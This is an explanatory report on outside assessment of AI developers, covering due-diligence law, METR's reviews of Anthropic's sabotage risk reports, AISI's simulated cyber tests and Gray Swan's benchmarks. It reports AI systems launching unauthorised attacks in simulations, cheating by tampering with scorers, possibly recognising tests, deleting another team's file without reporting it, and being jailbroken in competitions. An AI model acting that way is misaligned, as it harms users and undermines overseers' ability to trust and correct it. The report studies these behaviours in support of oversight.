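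Finally, suppose the assistant and a tired doctor both miss a patient's tumour. The group investigates, pays for treatment, compensates the patient, apologises and changes its procedure (step 6). The complaint file records all this. It may not settle whether the fault lay with the doctor, the vendor's adaptation or the underlying model, and other patients may have suffered the same error without ever learning of it. (Whether the group's careful records would help it in court is a question for the law of negligence.)

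### Investors, acquirers and public buyers

Buyers often use questionnaires like the hospital group's because they are cheap, but the company being checked writes the answers. A buyer that wants more assurance can put a warranty in the contract. A warranty is a promise that a statement is true, for example that the vendor has had no unreported security breach, and the buyer can claim money if the statement is false. Sellers often add "as far as we are aware", which is a problem because a seller that never checked is then the least likely to have to pay.

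An audit right lets the buyer, or an assessor it hires, inspect the seller's records. Few hospitals have staff who could use this right well. It also covers only the vendor's records, unless the vendor has negotiated a similar right with the developer.

An acquirer usually gets a closer look, because it is buying the whole company, including its past mistakes. Tomei and colleagues list five kinds of checks the buyer makes: financial, legal, operational, technical and market. For an AI company, the technical checks cover the models and the quality of the data, and the legal checks cover bias and liability for the system's decisions. But the purpose of due diligence, in a description they quote, is to make the buyer "comfortable enough to go through with the deal". A buyer can be comfortable with a dangerous product if someone else will bear the harm. Some AI providers promise to cover customers'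 losses through unlimited indemnities, which gives those customers less reason to ask how safe the system is.

Investors can question managers, file shareholder resolutions, vote against directors or sell their shares. The OECD thinks early investors have particular influence because they help to shape a young company's plans. It reports that from 2022 a coalition of investors approached 44 large digital companies, concentrating on those with no published AI principles, and helped push 14 more companies to publish some by 2023, bringing the total to 47 of the 150 companies in the benchmark the coalition used. This is a real result, but publishing principles is about the easiest thing an investor could ask for.

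Public buyers can set conditions before anyone bids, and large ones can change a whole industry. Tomei and colleagues give the example of the US military, which spends $916 billion a year and requires its suppliers to meet cybersecurity standards. They also note that small suppliers may be unable to afford compliance.

### The argument that markets can govern AI

Tomei and colleagues argue that investors and buyers, together with insurers and auditors, can govern AI by making risky developers pay more for money and win fewer contracts. They use a standard formula for how much an uncertain investment is worth to an investor:

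RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

The risk-adjusted value of an investment is RAV = E(X) − λσ(X), where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is the standard deviation of the return, which measures how uncertain it is, and λ is how much the investor dislikes uncertainty. Suppose a fund expects to make $100 million from an AI company, with a standard deviation of $60 million, and its λ is 0.5. The investment is worth 100 − 0.5 × 60 = $70 million to the fund. If the company then discloses its safety tests and incident records, and this reduces the standard deviation to $40 million, the value rises to $80 million. The company therefore has a reason to disclose this information even though its expected profit hasn't changed.

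The formula's weakness is that E(X) counts only the investor's own returns. If criminals use the company's model to attack a hospital and the company never has to pay, the result doesn't change. Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that the expected return leaves out harm to others unless someone adds it, and they don't claim that markets alone can protect society. They also accept that λ can be too high or too low. Investors who know little about AI may be too cautious, or they may take risks they would avoid if they understood them, especially when excitement about the technology is widespread.

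Their main proposal is standardised disclosure, in which developers would report things like error rates, incidents and computing power in a common format. This would help the hospital group, which now has to write its own questionnaire and can't easily compare two vendors' answers.

Their main example of investor due diligence is less convincing. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, BP lost $105 billion in market value, and investors pressed it to disclose more and improve its safety. But the investors who had studied BP before the spill did not prevent it.

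### What the French vigilance law has changed

France has had a legal duty of due diligence since 2017. The law covers French stock corporations with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide. Each must publish and carry out a yearly "vigilance plan" to prevent serious harm in its own business, its subsidiaries and its regular suppliers. Unions, campaigners and others with a justified interest can ask a court to order a better plan, and injured people can claim damages. Claimants must prove fault, damage and a causal link, according to Wolters Kluwer's *(Beyond) cosmetic compliance?*. The law originally included a fine of up to €30 million, but the Constitutional Court struck it down because the law didn't define a breach clearly enough.

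*ESG Ratings and the French Duty of Vigilance Law* (Gerner-Beuerle, Gomtsian and Schuster, 2026) counts 13 lawsuits so far. In 2023, in the first ruling on the content of a vigilance plan, a court found that La Poste, the French postal group, had not properly mapped the risks to workers. In March 2026, a court awarded damages for the first time, to six former employees of the cosmetics group Yves Rocher's Turkish subsidiary, which had dismissed 132 unionised employees in 2018, and to a union (L&E Global, *France*, 2026). Yves Rocher was ordered to pay, but Clifford Chance's *French court awards first-ever damages under the French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2026) describes the compensation as very limited.

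Later in 2026, a Paris court ordered TotalEnergies to revise its plan within six months to cover its Scope 3 emissions, which for an oil company come largely from customers burning its fuel. The company has appealed, according to Debevoise's *French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2026). The claimants had wanted the court to make TotalEnergies align its business strategy with the 1.5°C climate target, but Mongabay's *French court orders TotalEnergies to disclose climate impacts in vigilance plan* (2026) reports that they got less than they asked for. The company must improve its plan, but the order does not require it to sell less oil.

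Two studies have compared the ESG scores of companies covered by the law with those of companies outside it, before and after 2017. ESG scores are commercial ratings of how companies treat the environment and people and how well they are run. *Civil liability for lead firms in GVCs* (Lafarre and Rombouts, 2026) found that human rights scores rose, especially at companies that started low. Gerner-Beuerle and colleagues, using scores from the same provider for 141 listed companies, found that overall scores at the covered companies were 12 to 16 percent lower than they would otherwise have been. Social scores fell, while governance scores, which the law doesn't address, showed no significant change.

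Two studies of the same law used the same provider's ratings, but one found a rise in scores and the other a fall. Neither group thinks the scores are a good measure of harm. Lafarre and Rombouts suspect that the rise reflects better procedures and disclosure more than a reduction in harm. Gerner-Beuerle and colleagues suggest that the fall could mean companies stopped polishing their policies to please rating agencies, began to describe their risks more honestly, or complied only on paper while the law drew attention to their failings. In their data, the scores of covered and uncovered companies were already following different trends before the law, which they had to correct for, and only 59 companies had scores for the whole period. So nobody has yet shown whether the law has made workers in French companies' supply chains safer.

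SKEMA Publika's *The 2017 French Duty of Vigilance Law* found that the organisations it studied had often set up their vigilance teams late, and more because of pressure from EU rules than because of the French law. The cost seems bearable. Gerner-Beuerle and colleagues found no significant effect on financial performance. Durach and Wang, in a study summarised by ESCP Business School, found that costs rose at first but efficiency improved later, and that companies did not drop many suppliers.

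### The Global Network Initiative

Technology companies have been through voluntary checks of this sort for longer. Companies, campaigners, investors and academics launched the Global Network Initiative (GNI) in 2008. It has principles for how companies should respond when governments demand user data or the removal of content, and an assessor examines each member every two to three years.

The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Assessment Toolkit* (2024) sets out the procedure for assessing a company. The company picks an assessor from an accredited list and agrees the fee. The assessor reviews the company's policies and typically eight case studies, which show how it handled real demands. The company may draft most of the answers and case studies itself, and the assessor then verifies them. GNI's board, not the assessor, decides whether the company is making a "good faith effort" to follow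 the principles and improve over time.

The case studies are the best part of the assessment, because a policy that seems adequate may fail when a government threatens to arrest local staff. In 2021 and 2022, assessors interviewed 114 people and examined 88 cases at 11 companies, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Releases Public Report on 2021/2022 Independent Company Assessments* (2023). But companies need only show a good faith effort, which is a low standard. In the 2015/16 round, the board found all five companies (Facebook, Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft and Yahoo) compliant.

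Outsiders who score companies from public information are harsher. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Ranking Digital Rights Index* (2025) found that most big technology companies don't regularly assess how their targeted advertising and enforcement of their own rules affect users' rights. The two results are compatible because GNI looks at government demands, not advertising, and a company can pass a due diligence check in one area while neglecting another that affects more people.

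### The EU directive

The EU adopted the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive in 2024 and cut it back before it took effect. It now covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, up from 1,000 employees and €450 million (Eubelius, *Omnibus I package*). It also covers non-EU companies with €1.5 billion of turnover within the EU (DLA Piper, *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*). Legislators dropped the duty to adopt a climate transition plan and capped fines at 3% of worldwide turnover (Regulation Tomorrow, *Omnibus I CSRD and CS3D simplification*, 2026). Companies don't have to comply until July 2029.

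The directive's thresholds are based on a company's size, not its risk. The directive could therefore cover a large American developer because of its European sales, but it would not cover a European startup with 300 employees, no matter how dangerous the startup's model was.

### Is due diligence just box-ticking?

Critics say that a duty to follow a process produces paperwork. A company can hire consultants, fill in a risk register and carry on as before, and the French studies can't rule this out. Even a sincere assessment may fail if the method doesn't suit the technology. Thomas and colleagues cite the failures of Facebook's human rights impact assessment in Myanmar as a warning.

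Defenders reply that outsiders can use the paperwork to challenge a company. The court in the TotalEnergies case relied partly on the company's own disclosures, and La Poste lost because a union read its plan and found it too vague. A court can also order a better plan before anyone gets hurt, which a claim for damages can't achieve. A precise target isn't necessarily better than a vague duty, either. Gerner-Beuerle and colleagues describe an Indian rule that companies should spend at least 2% of their profits on social causes. After it was introduced, companies that had been spending more cut back towards the minimum.

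The reply is strongest where outsiders can read the documents and take the company to court, as French unions can. A patient in the hospital example can read the group's public summary, but the OECD's guidance alone gives that patient no right to see the vendor's answers or challenge them in court.

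## How do outside assessors examine a frontier AI developer today?

When the hospital group asked about the model underneath its diagnostic assistant, the frontier developer sent a link to public documents. A few outside organisations get much more access. They have read unpublished reports and tested models before public release, and in 2026 one spent eleven weeks working inside a developer.

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. Its dealings with Anthropic are unusually well documented, so they are a good example of how an engagement runs.

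### An engagement from start to finish

In early 2026, Anthropic drafted a report arguing that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means actions the model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic then brought in METR to check the argument. An appendix to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) gives the date of each step.

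Developers choose their own assessors. Anthropic says it looks for expertise in testing frontier models and for independence, so an evaluator shouldn't hold shares in the company (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). These conditions are sensible, but Anthropic decides who meets them. There are also outside standards, such as AEF-1, written by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. Bak-Coleman complains in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that AEF-1's check on employment misses recent jobs at the developer, past consulting and pending job offers.

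The developer and the assessor then agree on a contract. Anthropic and METR had a mutual non-disclosure agreement, under which Anthropic could remove sensitive information from METR's review. Because the two were still piloting the process, Anthropic could also veto publication. METR could disclose that redactions had been made, and Anthropic let it say publicly throughout that a review was under way. This last permission mattered because, if Anthropic had used its veto, the public would have known that a review existed and that Anthropic had blocked it. Assessors also need internal rules for protecting confidential information. METR sorts information into six levels of sensitivity, and only staff who need the most restricted material can see it (METR, 2026).

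METR's task was to assess Anthropic's argument about the risk of sabotage by its model. Anthropic's report covered eight ways the model could do damage, such as planting backdoors in code or poisoning the training data of future models, and made four general claims about why sabotage was unlikely. METR graded each claim on whether Anthropic had presented the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning was sound and whether METR agreed. Reviewing a developer's argument saves a lot of time, but the developer chooses which claims are assessed. METR could still point out omissions. For example, it thought the report should have stated the assumption that no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale, since another company's safeguards might be weaker.

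On 11 February, a small METR team received the draft report, including five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public version. Anthropic also shared a draft of its internal review. METR asked about more than two dozen points, partly in a shared Slack channel, and some took several rounds of messages. METR also used its own measurements, made for other purposes, of how long a task the model could complete.

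METR sent Anthropic a draft of its review on 25 February. Assessors normally let the company correct factual errors at this stage, but Anthropic was also able to revise its own report before the public saw METR's criticism. METR then dropped two issues it had called significant and six it had called minor. The revisions presumably improved Anthropic's report, and readers can see what changed because METR lists the issues it dropped.

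METR submitted the updated review for Anthropic's approval on 4 March, three weeks after it started. The only redaction was to reword one minor point about how Anthropic had trained the model. By then Opus 4.6 had been publicly available for weeks, so the review could not have delayed the launch. METR admitted that it would have been less confident in its conclusion without those uneventful weeks.

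In October 2026 Anthropic offered better terms, announcing that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools, and that Anthropic has given up its veto and can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and model architecture. But Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from a METR assessment published three weeks later. METR had begun that work in August, so older terms may have applied. The next few reports should show which redaction terms are now in force.

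The Opus 4.6 review is only one of the kinds of work that outside assessors do.

| Kind of work | What question does it answer? | What must the developer provide? | What does the developer control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | What can the model do, and do its safeguards work? | Early access, sometimes with filters switched off | Which version the assessor gets, and when |
| Review of a risk report | Does the developer's evidence support its conclusion? | The full report and answers to questions | Which claims to make, and what to redact |
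| Review of compliance with a safety framework | Did the developer follow its own rules? | Internal records and access to staff | How far the reviewer can look |
| Tests from public access | How does the product on sale behave? | Nothing that other customers don't get | Very little, apart from its terms of use |

### Tests before release

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. It was worried about several recent incidents in which AI systems told only to complete a hacking exercise had carried out unauthorised attacks, some on real targets. The attacks included supply-chain attacks, which reach a victim through software or suppliers it trusts.

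AISI tested whether Astra would do the same. It gave the model hacking exercises in which another AI model simulated everything Astra touched, so no attack could reach a real system. AISI also ran the tests with Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block such activity, switched off to see what the model would attempt without them. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI reports that Astra attempted a range of unauthorised attacks, and did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, two earlier OpenAI models.

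An ordinary customer can't switch those filters off, so a test like this needs the developer's cooperation. AISI learned what the model was inclined to do in a simulation, which helps predict how it might behave if the filters failed, but not how often they would fail.

AISI has also tested how well OpenAI's models can break into a network. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which security specialists had reviewed and which had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI again disabled the safeguards and warns that the results don't show how the models perform in public use,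 a limitation that matters as much as the score to a bank deciding whether to buy the model.

AISI is part of the British government, but private assessors also get early or internal access. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and could read the models' chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. METR examined whether AI agents might intentionally cause harm inside the companies that built them, considering the agents' means, motive and opportunity. Each company received a private report and could approve which non-public evidence METR used. Including four developers in one exercise makes comparison easier, but a reader can't tell whether the companies were equally willing to approve the use of evidence.

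### Reviews of a developer's own risk report

METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report agreed overall with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by the model's own misbehaviour was "very low but not negligible". However, METR also judged that several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis.

One of METR's objections was that many of the tests for harmful goals in Opus 4.6 used artificial scenarios. METR expected that the model could often recognise these as tests and behave accordingly, and Anthropic had not examined this in depth. METR also knew of bad behaviour that the tests had missed. While measuring the model's abilities, METR had caught it cheating in 19 runs, compared with five for its predecessor, though METR had not checked the two models in the same way.

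The other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. It relied mostly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed that the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR compared this with the system card, the document a developer publishes to describe a new model, and found that three people had first said such a replacement was likely and two that it was already possible. All five changed their minds after Anthropic followed up with them. METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them, though it couldn't tell how much.

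A careful reader found the problem with the survey without secret documents, but access to private information helped elsewhere. Anthropic told METR privately that an experiment on the model's ability to carry out hidden side tasks had methodological flaws, and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about hidden side tasks but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered mistakes in the other experiments.

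Anthropic has used this kind of review since at least October 2025, when METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) appeared. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument about the catastrophic risk from models that automate AI research. METR also wrote an updated review based on the changes it expected Anthropic to make, and promised another if the published version differed in ways that affected METR's opinion.

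METR disagreed with part of the risk report that Anthropic published in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public had little chance of working this out. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic said in the public version of the report that AI had "not yet" sped up research by a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and conceded that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

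METR wrote that review during a much longer engagement. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and how employees used AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

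Outsiders can't check much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, because the information could help other developers move faster. This is a fair reason, especially for anyone who worries about a race between AI companies. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers still have to take METR's word for how the evidence supports the conclusions, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

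### Reviews of compliance with a safety framework

Published reviews of whether a developer has followed its whole safety framework are very hard to find. A reviewer would look for proof that the developer kept each promise in the framework, much as an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checks whether a company follows its own procedures. For example, if the framework requires stronger security once a model crosses a threshold, the reviewer would find out when the model crossed it and what the developer did next.

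METR's review of the August report comes fairly close to a compliance check, since it deals with whether Anthropic's models had crossed one of the company's own thresholds. It also shows why compliance can be hard to judge. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's central estimate from test scores was that progress had become 1.9 times as fast, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. If a rule takes effect when the pace of progress doubles, two honest reviewers could disagree about whether the company had broken it.

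Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (secretly working against their developers), has proposed a method that would make such reviews easier. In its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the developer makes specific safety claims, and evaluators working inside the company try to verify or disprove them and then report publicly. Apollo limits its proposal to the risk of losing control of scheming models, but the method seems applicable to other risks too. Apollo warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if the company ignores their findings when it decides what to build.

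### Tests from public access alone

An assessor can avoid all these negotiations by testing products that anyone can use. The developer then can't choose the questions or hold back the results. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a public record of such tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, on 1 December 2026. It has 17 benchmarks and covers 78 models. The company's researchers write the benchmarks, run new models on them and publish every result.

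Gray Swan's reward hacking benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. Each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, someone asks the agent to free up space in storage that several teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

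GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. A newer Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0% of runs, so a buyer should look up the exact model rather than rely on the developer's name. There were so few scenarios that a small difference, such as GPT-6.2 Sol's 1.1% compared with Astra's 0.8%, is weak evidence that one model is less honest than another.

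Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people try to make models misbehave, and these can draw more testers than most developers could hire for the same period. In the second half of November 2026, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and got past the safeguards 157,308 times, about 2.8% of attempts.

Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents other researchers from checking whether the questions are fair. An outside tester sees what a model does but not the developer's records, and can't test a model that the developer uses only internally. Gray Swan doesn't explain on the tracker's front page how it got access to each model or whether any developer is a paying customer, both of which could affect whether the results are independent.

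### The developers' account of outside assessment

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body funded by frontier developers, lists three functions of third-party assessment. The first is confirmation, in which the assessor checks the developer's work by rerunning tests, reviewing the methods or following the reasoning from evidence to conclusion. METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report fits this description. The second is robustness testing, in which the assessor uses different methods to see whether the developer's conclusion holds up, as AISI did with its simulated attacks. The third is supplementation, in which outside experts design or run tests for which the developer lacks the knowledge or staff.

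Using outside experts to supplement a developer's own staff is useful, because an AI company may employ nobody who has worked with dangerous pathogens. But it isn't assurance in the accountants' sense if the results are only for the developer's own use. A developer that says it "worked with outside experts" on biological risk may mean that the experts checked its conclusions, or only that they helped write its tests.

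The Forum acknowledges that each method has weaknesses. A reviewer who only reads documents learns how safeguards are supposed to work and may miss how they fail under pressure. Rerunning a test takes time and computing power, and the same model can give different answers to the same question. Adversarial testers may miss an attack that criminals discover after release. The Forum also accepts that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, and that their results are difficult to compare without technical standards.

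On other points the account suits its funders. It says developers should engage assessors at whatever times and depths they think will produce useful results, and give them only the minimum information necessary. It also allows "internal assessors who are sufficiently independent" to do some of the open-ended testing it describes as third-party work. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, checks by a developer's own employees are first-party, no matter how independent-minded those employees are.

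In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations asked for much more when they signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want direct contact with the developer's board and the same access as its highly privileged employees, with exceptions for customers' data. They would allow redactions only for a limited time and for reasons such as security, privacy and intellectual property. They also want protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering report. Anthropic's October terms meet some of these requests, but its redactions in the November assessment would be harder to reconcile with the requests unless those redactions expire.

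### How many assessors are there, and who pays them?

Nobody keeps an official register of assessors. The AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members give a rough idea of who does this work, though not all of them examine frontier developers from the inside. AISI and other capable testers are not members. Anthropic names its current evaluators as METR, the biological-risk specialist SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. In October, Anthropic was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

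The people who run these organisations tend to know each other. Rajiv Dattani, for example, co-founded AIUC, the startup that certifies and insures AI agents. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, notes that Dattani also sits on METR's board and used to advise Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator. Bak-Coleman also objects to how much of the field's money comes from donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on AI risk. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports similar criticism from others. Such ties are probably hard to avoid in a field this small, which is a good reason to disclose them, but they don't show that any particular finding is wrong.

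METR took no payment from Anthropic for the eleven-week assessment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR employed mostly to analyse data. Donors are its main alternative. Transluce has carried out no paid evaluations. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, however, 32% of its revenue in 2025 came from the personal wealth of Anthropic employees and 6% from that of OpenAI employees, all as donations without conditions. AISI depends on the British taxpayer. (Whether payment changes what assessors find is a separate question, with evidence from older industries.)

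AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is trying to make this small field more like a profession. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded the donation-funded nonprofit and is its executive director. Brundage is also the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, the proposal for outside audits of the leading developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for a tiered accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors, with specialist qualifications. It also calls for insurers, investors, philanthropists and AI companies to pay for public reviews of audit quality. It places the best current practice at the lowest of its four AI Assurance Levels.

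METR's assessment at Anthropic gives a rough idea of how many people it would take to assess every frontier developer. It took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about 28 person-weeks. Doing the same once a year at each of the twelve companies that had published safety frameworks by December 2025 would take about 330 person-weeks, or roughly seven people working full-time. If each company also needed similar assessments of four other risks, the total would be about 35 people, which is a small number by the standards of accounting firms.

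Few people can assess a frontier AI developer. The Frontier Model Forum says there is a shortage of experts who can both draw out a model's full abilities and understand a field such as biosecurity. AI companies want to hire the same people and can usually pay them more. Assessors also need secure offices, computing power and the trust of companies that fear leaks to their rivals.

The pace of assessment is also a problem. Gray Swan's five newest reports, all on models from Google or OpenAI, are dated between 10 and 18 November 2026. An assessor who needs eleven weeks to study one company will often describe models that customers have already replaced.

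## What can an outside assessor verify about an AI system and its developer?

More people and more time would help outside assessors, but some claims would still be much harder to check than others. A developer might make all of the following claims about a model that it hopes to sell to a bank. They run roughly from the easiest to verify to the hardest:

1. A document exists, such as a plan for handling security incidents.
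2. Staff followed a procedure, such as testing every release for hacking ability.
3. Someone else can reproduce a test result.
4. The model on sale is the one that the developer tested.
5. The model lacks a dangerous capability.
6. The model's safeguards hold against skilled attackers.
7. The developer has no undisclosed model.
8. The model will behave well in conditions that nobody has tried.

The order can change with the assessor's access. An assessor with only a customer account can attack a safeguard repeatedly but cannot see whether staff followed a procedure.

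### Records, reruns and matching models

An assessor can verify that an incident plan exists by asking for it and reading it. The assessor should also check the file's history, since the developer could have written the plan just before the assessment. Both steps together might take an hour.

Checking that staff followed a procedure takes longer, and the assessor usually looks at a sample. Suppose the developer made 20 releases in a year and skipped the hacking tests for two of them. An assessor who picks three releases at random will miss both lapses about 72% of the time. Picking ten releases reduces this to about 24% but takes more than three times as much work.

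Records can also be incomplete, so the assessor needs to talk to the people who did the work. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks auditors primarily need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents is no better off than one with none. This is an exaggeration, since one dated log can prove that a test happened too late, but logs rarely show why somebody waived a rule.

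An assessor can check a developer's test results by running the test again. The developer might report that its model succeeded in 20 of 400 attempts at a set of hacking exercises. Because a model's answers vary, a rerun could give 17 or 24 without anyone having made a mistake, but the developer would need to explain a result of 90. A close match suggests that the developer reported its result honestly. It doesn't show that the exercises were good, because a badly designed test can give the same misleading result every time.

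The bank also needs to know that the model it will use is the one that was tested. An assessor inside the company can compare digital fingerprints of the tested and deployed models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. An assessor outside the company can send both versions the same prompts and compare the pattern of their answers. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to develop "statistical model signatures" for this purpose. But a match covers only the model, and the product also includes hidden instructions, filters and software that routes each question to one of several models. The developer can change any of these without changing the weights.

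### Why absence is harder to prove than presence

An assessor who sees a model break into a test network once has proved that it can, but even 400 failed attempts are much weaker evidence that it can't. The instructions may have been poor, the model may have lacked a tool it needed, a filter may have blocked it, or it may have refused to try. Criminals who use the model after its release will have months to find better instructions and tools.

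Assessors call the effort to get a model's best performance "elicitation". *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers can help by switching off the filters and supplying a "helpful-only" version of the model, which doesn't refuse requests. They can also let the assessor read the model's chain of thought, which helps to distinguish a refusal from a real inability. Good elicitation also takes time, but Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

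A short test therefore supports only a narrow conclusion. Brundage and colleagues give the example of an auditor who spends three weeks testing a system through its API, the connection that customers' software uses, and finds no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A reader could easily shorten this to "the system can't help with cyberattacks", which is a much stronger claim.

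An assessor's finding of a problem is solid evidence, but only about the model as it was on the day of the test. The developer may have fixed the problem since. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 evaluation reports from the previous three and a half years. For 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response. Companies may have fixed some of these problems without announcing it, but a bank that reads one of the reports would need someone to repeat the test to find out.

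### How much does a clean test prove?

Suppose an assessor runs 3,000 independent tests and the model passes them all. The failure rate could still be above zero, because a rare failure might not have turned up yet. If p is the chance of failure in any one test, the chance of passing all 3,000 is:

(1 − p)^3000

The usual approach is to find the failure rate p at which the chance of 3,000 clean tests in a row falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^3000 = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/3,000, or 0.1%. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so dividing 3 by the number of tests works for any large number of clean tests. If the true failure rate were higher than 0.1%, 3,000 clean tests in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore call 0.1% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

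For a popular model with 10 million uses a day, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 failures a day. The true number could be far lower, or even zero, but the assessor can't rule out 10,000 from these tests. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the assessor would need about 30 million tests without a failure.

Even the 0.1% bound is too low if the tests weren't independent. Suppose an assessor asks 300 questions ten times each. If the model tends to pass or fail a given question every time, the assessor has learned about little more than 300 cases, and the bound is closer to 1%. The bound also doubles if the person or program marking the answers overlooks half of the failures.

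The most important assumption is that the tests resemble real use. Suppose the tests left out long conversations, which make up 1% of customers' use of the model. The model could fail in every long conversation, 100,000 times a day, and the assessor would still find no failures in 3,000 tests.

The bound also applies only to the kind of use the tests represent. Suppose all 3,000 tests were requests for help with hacking. If one use in 10,000 is such a request, the model receives 1,000 a day and would be expected to help with at most about one. That is a far better result from the same number of tests. But criminals don't behave like a random sample. Someone who makes 1,000 attempts against a safeguard that fails 0.1% of the time has a 63% chance of getting through at least once, even without learning anything from the failed attempts.

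### Safeguards, hidden models and new conditions

No assessor can sensibly certify that a safeguard is unbreakable. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported that every system AISI had tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass. However, AISI's testers needed several hours to find a general way around one model's safety rules, when a model of the previous generation had taken them minutes. An assessor can therefore more usefully report how much effort a safeguard withstood, for example that four specialists attacked it for 40 hours and failed.

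To show that a developer has no undisclosed model, an assessor has to work out how the developer used all its computers. Suppose the developer has 100,000 AI chips, which gives it 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its known projects used 65 million, the assessor has to explain the other 7 million. The chips may have been idle or under repair, or they may have trained another model. The assessor would also need to know about any chips the developer rented elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues call this "compute accounting". They admit it is hard to do well and expect auditors to rely on the developer's own account in less demanding audits.

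Nobody can fully verify how a model will behave in new conditions, because all the evidence comes from old ones. An assessor can learn more by varying the tests and monitoring the model after its release, but models may behave differently when tested. Researchers interviewed 25 experts for AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, and the experts disagreed about how much weight current tests of alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended) can carry in a decision to release it. A model's visible reasoning is also becoming less reliable as evidence. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for AISI in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

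### What better access adds

With black-box access, an assessor can send a model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. White-box access covers all the internals, including the weights and the activations, which are the values the model computes as it runs. It also lets the assessor train the model further, for example to see how good it could become at hacking.

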